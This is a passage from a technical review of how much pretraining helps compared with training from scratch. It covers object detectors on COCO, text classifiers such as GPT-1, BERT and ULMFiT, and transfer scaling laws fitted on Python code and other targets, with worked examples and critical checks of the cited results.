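He and colleagues conclude that labelling target data may be a better use of money than building a larger classification dataset. That seems right for a detector with a few thousand images, although drawing boxes on a picture costs much more than naming one object in it.

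### Stronger augmentation can turn the tie into a loss

He and colleagues used little data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, and their main runs only flipped images left to right. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, tried four levels of augmentation with a different detector and a larger backbone, EfficientNet-B7, and trained each version until it stopped improving. Pretraining on ImageNet raised AP from 39.2 to 39.5 with simple flips and crops, but lowered it from 44.3 to 43.3 with the strongest augmentation.

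Pretraining still helped when data were scarce. On a fifth of COCO, about 24,000 images, it raised AP from 30.7 to 33.3, but on half of COCO it lowered AP from 39.6 to 38.8. The crossover comes at a much larger dataset than in the 2018 experiment, where 10,000 images were enough for a tie. The larger backbone may need more data to learn from scratch, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The 10,000-image figure comes from one detector and is not a general rule.

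Zoph and colleagues also found that the ImageNet photographs could improve a detector trained on all of COCO if they were used for self-training instead of pretraining. In self-training, a detector trained on COCO draws boxes around objects in the ImageNet photographs, whose original labels are not used. A second detector then trains on both sets of boxes. This raised the score by 1.3 points on the full COCO dataset, where pretraining on the ImageNet labels had lowered it by a point, and by 3.4 points on a fifth of the dataset.

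Another variant trained the network on ImageNet classification and COCO detection at the same time. With a fifth of the COCO data, it gained 2.9 points over training from scratch, compared with 2.6 points from pretraining. It made only 19 passes over ImageNet, while the pretrained network had made 350.

Self-training takes more computation than fine-tuning, which was 1.3 to 8 times faster than the alternatives. Self-training also doesn't replace pretraining when the target dataset is very small. Zoph and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel in PASCAL images, using 1,500 training images. The networks scored above 85 with good pretrained weights and 41.5 without them.

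### Does long fine-tuning wear the pretrained features away?

The harm from pretraining when data are plentiful is surprising, since a pretrained network can in principle reach any solution that a randomly initialized one can. Zoph and colleagues suggest that ImageNet features discard information about position. The learning rate may also have contributed, because they describe one rate for all their detectors, and fine-tuning usually works best at a lower rate than training from scratch does.

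Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022), in *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*, argue that long fine-tuning itself erodes the advantage of pretraining. The longer a backbone trains on COCO, the further it moves from pretrained weights that were better for detection than any it could learn from COCO alone. They tested this by freezing the backbone and training only the rest of the detector, for up to 600 passes over COCO.

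With a large set of trainable layers around a ResNet-101 backbone, the detector scored 50.4 when trained from scratch, 51.1 after fine-tuning, and 51.8 with the backbone frozen. Pretraining on the 300 million images of JFT-300M instead of ImageNet made no difference after fine-tuning but raised the score with a frozen backbone to 52.8. This is good evidence that long fine-tuning can hide the benefit of a better source dataset.

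However, with a smaller set of trainable layers, freezing the ImageNet backbone cut the score from 48.6 to 42.1, well below the 48.4 that the same detector reached from scratch. Classification features evidently need a lot more processing to support detection, and when the other layers are too small to do it, the backbone has to be trained too.

### Pretraining on hidden image patches does better

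Zoph and colleagues also pretrained a backbone with SimCLR, a method that learns from ImageNet photographs without labels. This lowered AP by 0.7 points, the same amount as pretraining with labels.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, ran a broader comparison using Mask R-CNN with a Vision Transformer backbone. They tried five initialisations and tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each. They trained the pretrained detectors for up to 100 passes over COCO and the randomly initialised ones for up to 400. An overlapping team, Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), repeated some of the comparison with an improved detector in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*. In the table, "Base" and "Large" are backbone sizes.

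| Starting weights | Base, 2021 | Large, 2021 | Base, 2022 | Large, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet with labels | 47.9 | 49.3 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-21k with labels | not tested | not tested | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| MoCo v3, no labels | 47.9 | 49.3 | not tested | not tested |
| BEiT, hidden patches | 49.8 | 53.3 | not tested | not tested |
| MAE, hidden patches | 50.3 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

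Pretraining on standard ImageNet labels again did slightly worse than no pretraining. MoCo v3, which like SimCLR trains a network to represent altered copies of a photograph in similar ways, did no better. But BEiT and MAE, which hide parts of each image and train the network to fill them in, beat random initialisation in every test. MAE's lead in these 2022 tests was wider for the larger backbone, at 4.6 points.

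More training time is unlikely to close this gap. In the 2021 benchmark, the randomly initialised detectors typically showed signs of overfitting by 400 passes, so they had stopped gaining from extra steps. MAE pretraining also keeps its advantage when the target dataset has 118,000 images, which was enough to cancel the benefit of pretraining on ImageNet's labels.

The 2021 team sorted the detectors' mistakes by type. Detectors from all five starting points were about equally accurate at naming objects they had located properly. Those pretrained with BEiT and MAE missed fewer objects and placed their boxes more accurately than those pretrained with labels. BEiT and MAE train a network to fill in hidden patches, so it has to work out what belongs at a particular place in the picture, which may be why this kind of pretraining suits detection.

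The gain required a lot of pretraining. The MAE backbones had gone through ImageNet 1,600 times, or about 2 billion images, although most of the benefit had arrived by 800 passes. The gain may also come partly from making up for how little image structure is built into the Vision Transformer. In 2022 the team tried MAE on a transformer with more built-in structure, and MAE's lead over pretraining with ImageNet-21k labels was 1.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the plain Large model. They had not tuned MAE for the new architecture, so the true difference between the two leads may be smaller.

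### Detectors since 2025

The leading recent detectors start from pretrained backbones, and their developers mostly compare one kind of pretraining with another. Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen, trained a detector with 100 million weights on top, and reached the best results then reported on COCO. Vasconcelos and colleagues had already found that freezing the backbone works if the remaining layers are large enough, and the DINOv3 result demonstrates this much more strongly.

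Better pretraining also helps small, fast detectors for live video. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) replaced one pretrained backbone with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and AP on COCO rose from 51.6 to 53.6. The DINOv2 backbone has two more layers than the one it replaced, which may account for part of this gain. Extra pretraining on Objects365, a separate detection dataset, raised AP to 54.3. The largest RF-DETR model reached 60.1. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reached 57.8 with a model less than half that size.

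However, a well-designed network can make up for lighter pretraining. In *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*, Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026) studied a fast detector whose backbone had learned from 4 million extra images and from another model's outputs before training on ImageNet. Without those extra stages, its AP fell from 53.4 to 51.6. Their own design, pretrained on ImageNet alone, reached 54.3 and ran slightly faster. The extra pretraining therefore improved the old design by 1.8 points even with all of COCO to learn from, but this was less than the 2.7-point gain from changing the architecture.

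*Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows* (Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compares pretraining with training from scratch in very small networks, of the kind that run on microcontrollers. The detectors had backbones of 17,000 to 3.6 million weights. They were trained on street and surveillance images, then tested on another dataset or on infrared pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet and then COCO clearly improved results for the larger backbones. For the smallest, the differences were mostly no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, and training from scratch sometimes gave better results. The target datasets were small, with about 4,000 and 12,000 training images, and all the detectors trained for the same number of passes, which normally favours pretraining. The smallest networks probably have too little capacity to retain what can be learned from ImageNet.

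## How much does pretraining improve narrow language tasks?

Pretraining usually helps more on language tasks than on photographs. The classic evidence is from 2018, when Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, on eight tasks and also trained the same network on them from scratch (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). The average score was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without. The gain depends heavily on the task. In recent comparisons, it ranges from about one point for classifying hotel reviews with plenty of labeled examples to about 20 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

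### From predicting words to classifying text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-word prediction, the network receives the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −log p, as in classification, with the actual next token as the correct answer. GPT-1's pretraining therefore maximises

Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁),

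where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use. GPT-1 learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books.

Google's BERT learned by masked-word prediction, which means predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. The mask marker never appears in the target task, so using it every time would have made pretraining less like fine-tuning.

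Masked-word prediction and next-word prediction are both still used for pretraining. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, using 38 models and more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Masked-word prediction generally gave better results, but next-word prediction made better use of limited data and led to more stable fine-tuning.

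To turn GPT-1 into a classifier, an engineer takes the list of numbers, h, that the last layer produces at the final token and adds one new layer:

P(y | x) = softmax(hW).

Here x is the text, y is the label, W holds the new weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. BERT instead uses the numbers at a special marker placed before every text. In the smaller BERT, h has 768 numbers, so a two-way classifier adds only 1,536 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones. If the task compares two sentences, the engineer joins them with a separator into one input. Fine-tuning GPT-1 usually took only three passes over the target data.

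### Early results with recurrent networks

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le pretrained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They pretrained it either to predict the next word or to read a whole document and then reproduce it. They tested it mainly on IMDb, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training examples. The error rate was 13.50% when the network was trained from scratch and 7.24% when it was first pretrained to reproduce reviews. Next-word pretraining also greatly reduced the error rate, though the paper gives the result as 7.64% in one place and 8.98% in another.

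On Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of single-sentence reviews, pretraining on the task's own text didn't help. The error stayed at 20.3% with the reproduction task and rose to 21.7% with next-word prediction. Adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to the pretraining data cut the error to 16.7%.

Some of the early gain from pretraining came from making recurrent networks easier to train. Dai and Le trained networks to sort encyclopedia abstracts from DBpedia into 14 categories, using 560,000 labelled examples. Next-word pretraining cut the error from 13.64% to 1.50%, but a network trained from scratch reached 1.32% when it had to predict the label at every step instead of only at the end. On a set of newsgroup emails, however, the same change raised the from-scratch error from 18.0% to 71.6%.

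ELMo, the next major step, kept the pretrained network frozen. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (*Deep contextualized word representations*, 2018) trained LSTMs to predict words in both directions and passed their outputs as extra features to task-specific networks. Scores rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on all six tasks, with the smallest gain on a sentence-inference dataset of about 550,000 training pairs. These figures probably understate the benefit of pretraining, because some baselines already used pretrained word vectors. ELMo also saved training time. In labelling who did what to whom, the baseline took 486 epochs to reach its best score, and the network with ELMo passed that score after 10.

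### ULMFiT and the 100-label result

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, made fine-tuning a whole language model practical on small datasets. Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

1. Train an LSTM to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue next-word training on the target task's text, ignoring the labels.
3. Add a classifier and train it on the labels, unfreezing the pretrained layers one at a time from the last to the first.

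The earlier layers also get smaller learning rates, and the overall rate rises quickly before falling slowly. When Howard and Ruder dropped these precautions and fine-tuned every layer at once, the IMDb error was lowest after one epoch and then rose.

With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When its second stage of training also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched training from scratch on 100 times as many. On AG, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the figures were 20 and 50 times. Howard and Ruder's abstract gives only the 100-fold figure and doesn't mention the unlabelled reviews, which is misleading for anyone with only 100 labelled texts.

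The comparison probably favours ULMFiT somewhat, because Howard and Ruder tuned its settings on IMDb and used the same settings for training from scratch. But the gap was still large on two of the three datasets with all the training labels available.

| Validation error | TREC-6 (5,500 questions) | IMDb (25,000 reviews) | AG (120,000 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier from scratch | 13.36% | 9.93% | 6.81% |
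| No Wikipedia pretraining | 10.67% | 5.63% | 5.52% |
| All three stages | 5.69% | 5.00% | 5.38% |

The middle row apparently still includes next-word training on the target text. If so, most of the IMDb gain came from training on the reviews, while pretraining on Wikipedia mattered more for the short questions in TREC-6.

Usherwood and Smit (2019) point out in *Low-Shot Classification* that a deep network trained from scratch on 100 examples is a weak baseline. They compared BERT with older classifiers that rely mainly on which words and short phrases a text contains. On three-way sentiment tasks, BERT beat the best of these by 9.7% on average with 100 labels per class, but by only 1.8% with 1,000.

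*The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (van der Burgh and Verberne, 2019) found a more lasting advantage in Dutch. With 1,600 labelled book reviews, ULMFiT scored at least 89.54% in all ten runs, while a support vector machine, one of the older classifiers, scored 89.16% with all 15,000. ULMFiT's language model had also trained on the text of 105,000 reviews, which the support vector machine used only to decide how much weight to give each word.

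### GPT-1 with and without pretraining

Radford and colleagues' GPT-1 replaced the LSTM with a transformer, a network that can relate any token directly to earlier ones. The table shows GPT-1's results on each task, with the training-set sizes that Devlin and colleagues list.

| Task | Training examples | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 26.5 |
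| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 2.9 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 51.1 |
| QQP: are two Quora questions equivalent? | 363,000 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 4.8 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 6.1 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 108,000 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 16.9 |
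| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 2.2 |

CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, MRPC and QQP scores are F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms), and the rest are accuracy. The average drop is 14.8 points, or about a fifth of the pretrained score, although the paper calls it "14.8%".

The number of labeled examples explains only part of how much a task gains from pretraining. STS-B and CoLA have few examples and gained the most, but QNLI gained more than twice as much as SST-2 despite having more examples. Pretraining added 6.1 points even on MNLI, which has 392,000 examples.

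Neither version of the network learned much on RTE or MRPC, so the small gains there are weak evidence against the rule that pretraining helps most when data are scarce. Guessing scores about 50% on RTE, and calling every MRPC pair equivalent gives an F1 of about 80. Better pretraining got more out of the same labels. The smaller BERT scored 66.4 on RTE and 88.9 on MRPC. It is the same size as GPT-1 and has nearly the same architecture, but it uses context on both sides of each word and learned from more text.

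Radford and colleagues don't report tuning the from-scratch network separately or training it for longer, so some of the gaps may overstate the benefit of pretraining. The training recipe clearly matters, since similar networks trained from scratch in *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) reached only about 61% on MNLI, compared with 75.7% for GPT-1's from-scratch network, and scored zero on CoLA.

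*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) found that fine-tuning a pretrained BERT usually did much better than training the same network from scratch, especially on small datasets, and that the training loss fell more smoothly. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), networks trained from scratch on STS-B and QNLI did worse than a pretrained BERT that had not been fine-tuned.

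### Why labels teach so little about language

A network learns almost nothing about grammar or word meanings from a label such as "positive". IMDb's 25,000 binary labels contain at most 25,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. The labeled reviews contain roughly 6 million words, and a network trained to predict the next word learns from every one of them.

Image labels carry little information too, but the images themselves help more than words do. Two photographs of cats share shapes and textures in their pixels, and a convolutional network is built to detect local patterns. The words "superb" and "excellent" have no such resemblance, so a network that starts with random numbers for each word can learn that they are similar only from the labels on the reviews that contain them. If a word appears in three reviews, the network has three labels to learn its meaning from, and each label also depends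 on a couple of hundred other words.

Grammar is much harder to learn from labels than sentiment, which a few common words often reveal. In CoLA, the label marks a sentence as unacceptable without showing which word is wrong or why. Similarity and inference also depend on what words mean and how they fit together, and a network can learn both from unlabelled text.

Architecture may partly explain why pretraining helps more in language than in vision, since most language networks are now transformers, which also depend heavily on pretraining when they process images. But it is unlikely to be the whole reason. LSTMs gained substantially from pretraining in 2015, and a Vision Transformer gained only 2.7 points on cell images in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*.

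### Recent comparisons of the same network

Two recent papers compare pretraining with training from scratch on several language tasks. Aliane, Aliane and Semmar (2026), in *AraSSM*, pretrained a network of 105 million weights on about 80 gigabytes of Arabic text, using masked-word prediction. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained networks of 124 to 774 million weights in Indonesian and Tamil, using next-word prediction. The table shows results for their largest networks, with pretraining on text originally written in each language.

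| Source | Task | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliane and colleagues | Arabic sentiment | 95.3 | 96.4 | 1.1 |
| Aliane and colleagues | Arabic inference | 52.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Velasco and Roque | Indonesian sentiment | 56.0 | 63.7 | 7.7 |
| Velasco and Roque | Indonesian inference | 37.1 | 56.6 | 19.5 |
| Velasco and Roque | Indonesian toxicity | 41.0 | 54.7 | 13.7 |
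| Velasco and Roque | Tamil sentiment | 75.8 | 86.2 | 10.4 |
| Velasco and Roque | Tamil inference | 40.0 | 43.4 | 3.4 |

The Arabic inference gap is probably larger than pretraining alone would produce, because Aliane and colleagues trained the randomly initialised network with the same low learning rate and three training passes as the pretrained one. It scored 52.8%, far below the 75.7% that GPT-1's architecture reached from scratch on a similar English task.

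Aliane and colleagues also report gains of 33.5 points for finding names in text and 51.3 for answering questions about a passage. But they acknowledge that these gains can't be credited to masked-word prediction alone, because the pretrained network had extra training on larger labelled datasets for both tasks. The from-scratch network scored only 12.5 out of 100 on question answering, which shows how little a network can learn from about 700 examples.

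Velasco and Roque's comparison is fairer because they searched the same range of settings for networks with and without pretraining. Without pretraining, making the network larger didn't help. Indonesian sentiment accuracy stayed at about 56% at all three sizes, and inference accuracy fell from 43.0% in the smallest network to 37.1% in the largest. On a causal-reasoning task with about 1,000 training examples, every network stayed close to chance, pretrained or not.

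Pretraining improved sentiment results by only 1.1 points in Arabic but by 7.7 in Indonesian and 10.4 in Tamil, which is surprising because all three had roughly 100,000 labelled examples. One likely reason is the test data. The Arabic network was trained and tested on hotel reviews from the same collection, where the same telltale words recur. Velasco and Roque trained on machine-translated English reviews and tested on text originally written in Indonesian or Tamil, so memorising telltale words from the training set would have helped less.

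More labeled data narrows pretraining's advantage but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. *ForeCite* (2025) used a language model with about a billion weights to predict how often researchers would cite a paper. Training the model from random weights instead of pretrained ones lowered the correlation between predicted and actual citation rates by 0.617 with less training data and by 0.313 with more.

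### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones

Many people now classify text by giving a large language model written instructions, with no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and without changing its weights. Comparing this with a fine-tuned BERT tests whether a small model trained on many labelled examples can do as well as a large general one given few or none. It doesn't measure the value of pretraining, because both models are pretrained, the larger one usually on far more text.

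*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared small fine-tuned models from the BERT family with prompted models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often more accurate, and had between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and latency. These savings matter most to someone who already has labelled examples and needs to classify millions of texts.

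Large models may still catch up with small fine-tuned models in accuracy, a question that *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) describes as unsettled. In its review of earlier work, small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude prompted without examples on every task in one set of tests. In another comparison, large models given a few examples in the prompt matched the small ones on some datasets but not others. Large models came closest on simple sentiment and fell further behind on finer emotional categories. Stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now available, so these results may already be out of date.

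## How much target data does pretraining replace?

When an engineer has very little target data, pretraining can replace hundreds of times that amount. The multiple shrinks as the target dataset grows, and with abundant data, pretraining can make a small model perform worse than training from scratch. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), using language models pretrained on English text and fine-tuned on Python code, and fitted a short formula to the results. Later studies agree that pretraining saves target data, but the formula's numbers haven't held for other tasks.

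### Transfer measured in characters of code

Hernandez and colleagues measure the data saved by pretraining as the effective data transferred, D_T. This is the extra Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would need to reach the fine-tuned model's loss. On a plot of loss against the amount of Python, D_T is the horizontal distance between the fine-tuned and from-scratch curves.

A pretrained model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python performs as if it had been trained from scratch on D_F + D_T characters, where D_T is the amount of Python that pretraining replaces. The ratio (D_F + D_T) / D_F is the data multiplier. Howard and Ruder found that fine-tuning on 100 labelled film reviews could match training from scratch on 1,000, a multiplier of 10 measured at only one dataset size. For detectors on COCO, the multiplier from ImageNet labels had fallen to about 1 by 10,000 images.

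Measuring transfer by the amount of target data it replaces is useful because that data usually costs money. An engineer can compare the saving with the cost of collecting more examples, which is hard to do with a difference in loss.

### The Python experiment

Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained transformers to predict the next token of Python in three ways:

- on Python alone, from random weights;
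- on English text first, then on Python;
- on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages first, then on Python.

The text came from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The Python, about 22 billion characters, came from public GitHub repositories. Model size and dataset size each varied by a factor of about 10,000. Every model trained until its held-out loss stopped improving, so the gap shouldn't be due to stopping training too early.

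With a small, fixed amount of Python, making a from-scratch model larger soon stopped helping. Pretrained models kept improving as they grew. For small fine-tuning sets, Hernandez and colleagues found that this formula fitted the transferred data well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T and D_F are in characters, and N is the number of model weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constant k sets the overall amount of transfer. The exponents α and β control how quickly D_T grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the model, respectively.

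| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Because β was the same for both sources, Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends on the architecture and the target but not on the source. They interpret α as a measure of the distance between source and target, with a smaller α meaning that the two are closer. Two sources and one target are weak evidence for either interpretation.

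### A worked example

Take a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters.

That is about 475 times the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues read about 1,000 times off their graph for the same case. A formula fitted over such a wide range can easily be off by a factor of two at a single point, so it is better for rough estimates than for setting a data budget.

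If the model gets 100 times as much Python, D_T rises only by a factor of 100^0.18, or 2.3, so the multiplier falls about 44-fold, from 475 to 11.

| Pretraining data | D_T with 300,000 characters | D_T with 30 million characters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 140 million (475 times D_F) | 330 million (11 times) |
| Half text, half other code | 550 million (1,800 times) | 850 million (28 times) |

Pretraining on other programming languages multiplies the transferred data by 3.8 with the small Python set and by 2.6 with the larger one. Hernandez and colleagues had expected code to help more, and they conclude that training on Python itself is much better than training on other languages.

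The formula behind the right-hand column applies only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where D_F is at most a tenth of D(N). They define D(N) as the amount of Python that brings a model of size N to 99% of the performance it would reach with unlimited Python. So the 30-million-character figures are valid only if D(N) for a 40-million-weight model is at least 300 million characters, and their estimates of D(N) were noisy.

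The fit no longer holds past that limit, partly because the loss curves there are nearly flat. A tiny change in the fine-tuned model's loss greatly changes the estimate of how much data a model trained from scratch would need to match it.

Making the model ten times as large multiplies the transferred data, D_T, by about 2.4, roughly the same gain as using 100 times as much fine-tuning data. But D_T is measured against a from-scratch model of the same size, so the baseline changes as the model grows. A larger D_T means that pretraining saves more data at that size, and doesn't by itself show how much lower the loss is.

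### Ossification

The smallest pretrained models, with about a million weights, ended up worse than models trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. They failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). D_T is then negative, but the formula gives only positive values.

Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. The idea is that pretraining sets the weights in a way that later training can't fully undo, which makes them a bad initialisation. They did not investigate whether better tuning would fix it, and they say larger models might behave differently.

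Repetition in the pretraining data is one possible cause of ossification. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), reports that when 90% of the pretraining data consisted of repeats, at the most damaging repetition rate, a model did worse on Python than one trained from scratch. The harm was smaller with 50% repeats, where a fine-tuned model with 800 million weights performed like a from-scratch model with about 500 million. These results show that ossification can happen in larger models, but not that it usually does, because few engineers would choose pretraining data that bad.

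In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) found a milder form of the problem in more than 450 runs, with models of up to a billion weights. They pretrained each model on web text and then continued on a second dataset, such as code or mathematics. A longer first stage lowered the loss at the start of the second stage but made it fall more slowly from there. The scaling exponent on second-stage data shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the number of first-stage tokens.

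If that trend continued, a lightly pretrained model would eventually overtake a heavily pretrained one. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in very long runs, but the differences were too small to separate from noise. They did find one when they built a billion-weight model by duplicating the layers of a trained model half its size. With enough further training, a billion-weight model trained from scratch did better than the duplicated one. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can also harm ordinary fine-tuning.

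### What could be wrong with the Python numbers

Hernandez and colleagues used training settings that suited from-scratch training on English. They tried a few other learning rates for fine-tuning large models on small datasets and saw no improvement, but the search was not thorough.

The learning rate schedule creates a more specific problem for the small datasets. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 3,000 steps, which covered about 1.6 billion tokens at the batch size used. The smallest dataset had 100,000 tokens, and training on it ended long before the learning rate reached its full value. A low learning rate probably hurts a model with random weights more than a pretrained one, because its weights must change more. If so, the largest multipliers are too high.

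Stray Python in the English pretraining text could also inflate the result. The larger text-only models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. To test whether stray code explained this, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much Python to the pretraining data. They reasoned that the effective Python data should double if stray code were the whole explanation. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer from English.

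The check is sensible, but it assumes that Python mixed into text is worth no more than the same Python alone. If it were worth about 3.5 times as much, stray code making up less than 0.1% of the text would produce the same numbers. The experiment therefore makes contamination a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The biggest limitation is that Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python. They also used only transformers trained on next-token prediction, and they say it is unclear whether the formula would hold for other pairs of datasets or for supervised tasks.

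### Human languages, heartbeats and particles

De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) took the same measurement between human languages in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*. They pretrained a 65-million-weight model on English, Russian or Chinese, then fine-tuned it on 6 million bytes of another language. Pretraining replaced 26 to 175 megabytes of target-language data, with most values between 50 and 100, or about 8 to 17 times the fine-tuning set.

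The source language mattered less than one might expect. Pretraining replaced 101 megabytes of Arabic data when the source was English, 99 when it was Russian and 91 when it was Chinese. For a model and dataset of this size, the Python formula would give nearly 300 million characters, several times more than most of these values. It would be odd if pretraining on English helped a model more with Python than with Spanish, so the gap probably reflects differences in the training set-up as well as in the languages.

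The formula's interpretation fits heart recordings much less well. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on 2.3 million labelled electrocardiograms and fitted the same equation on six target tasks. Fine-tuning saved data on all six, but the exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59 on three tasks close to the pretraining task and 0.42 on a more distant one, detecting structural heart disease. Under Hernandez and colleagues' interpretation, the closer tasks should have had the smaller exponents.

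An exponent above 1 also means that the multiplier grows with the target dataset, whereas the Python multiplier falls. This growth can't continue indefinitely if the two loss curves eventually meet, so the fit probably holds only over a limited range of dataset sizes.

The effect of model size also reversed in the heart study, where smaller pretrained models tended to save relatively more data. This may be because the pretraining labels, which covered only six conditions, gave large models far less to learn than next-token prediction does. Li and colleagues found that models trained on these labels stopped improving at recognising the six conditions beyond about a million weights.

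*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares training from scratch with four kinds of pretraining in particle physics, at twelve model sizes with five runs of each. Pretraining that included simulations of physics beyond the current standard theory lowered the loss at every size, and by more in larger models. This result concerns loss rather than data saved, but it is consistent with the Python experiment.

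In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 130 single-language models from a multilingual one and compared them with models trained from scratch. The better starting point switched from one to the other as the computing budget changed.

### Barnett's transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-weight language model from 15 points in its pretraining. Barnett used five small target datasets and fitted a formula that Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, had developed for moving from computer-generated images to real ones:

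L = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E

L is the loss after fine-tuning, p the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and A, a and b are fitted constants. As p grows without limit, the term containing it vanishes and only G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, is left in the brackets. A large gap means that even unlimited pretraining leaves a lot to learn from the target data.

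| Target dataset | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.54 |

The gap shows whether to spend money on fine-tuning data or on pretraining. Barnett's fitted values imply that, by the end of pretraining, doubling the fine-tuning data would cut the removable part of the loss by about 8% on the invented biographies, while doubling the pretraining would cut it by less than 1%. On the mathematics papers, doubling the fine-tuning data would cut it by 4% and doubling the pretraining by 8%. It makes sense that more pretraining would help so little with the biographies, since web text contains no facts about invented people.

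But G doesn't reliably measure how far apart two datasets are. DNA has a smaller gap than a statistics textbook. Barnett explains that the genome has little structure for a model to learn, so there is little to gain from fine-tuning. The emails were in the pretraining data, yet their gap is more than three times that of mathematics papers written after that data was collected.

Barnett's formula also disagrees with the Python one about how much data pretraining replaces. Setting the loss of a pretrained model equal to that of a model with no pretraining (p^−a becomes 1) and solving for the data the second model needs gives

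f_scratch = f × [(G + A) / (G + A · p^−a)]^(1/b).

The multiplier in this equation doesn't depend on f, while the Python multiplier falls 44-fold when the data grows 100-fold. The solution printed in Barnett's appendix differs, but it contains an algebraic error and would mean that pretraining always reduces the effective data.

Neither version of the formula is suitable for comparing pretraining with training from scratch. With the constants for the invented biographies, the formula predicts that a model with no pretraining would have a loss above 100 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, while guessing at random among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The formula is useful for comparing different amounts of pretraining, which is what Barnett designed it for.

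### A formula for images

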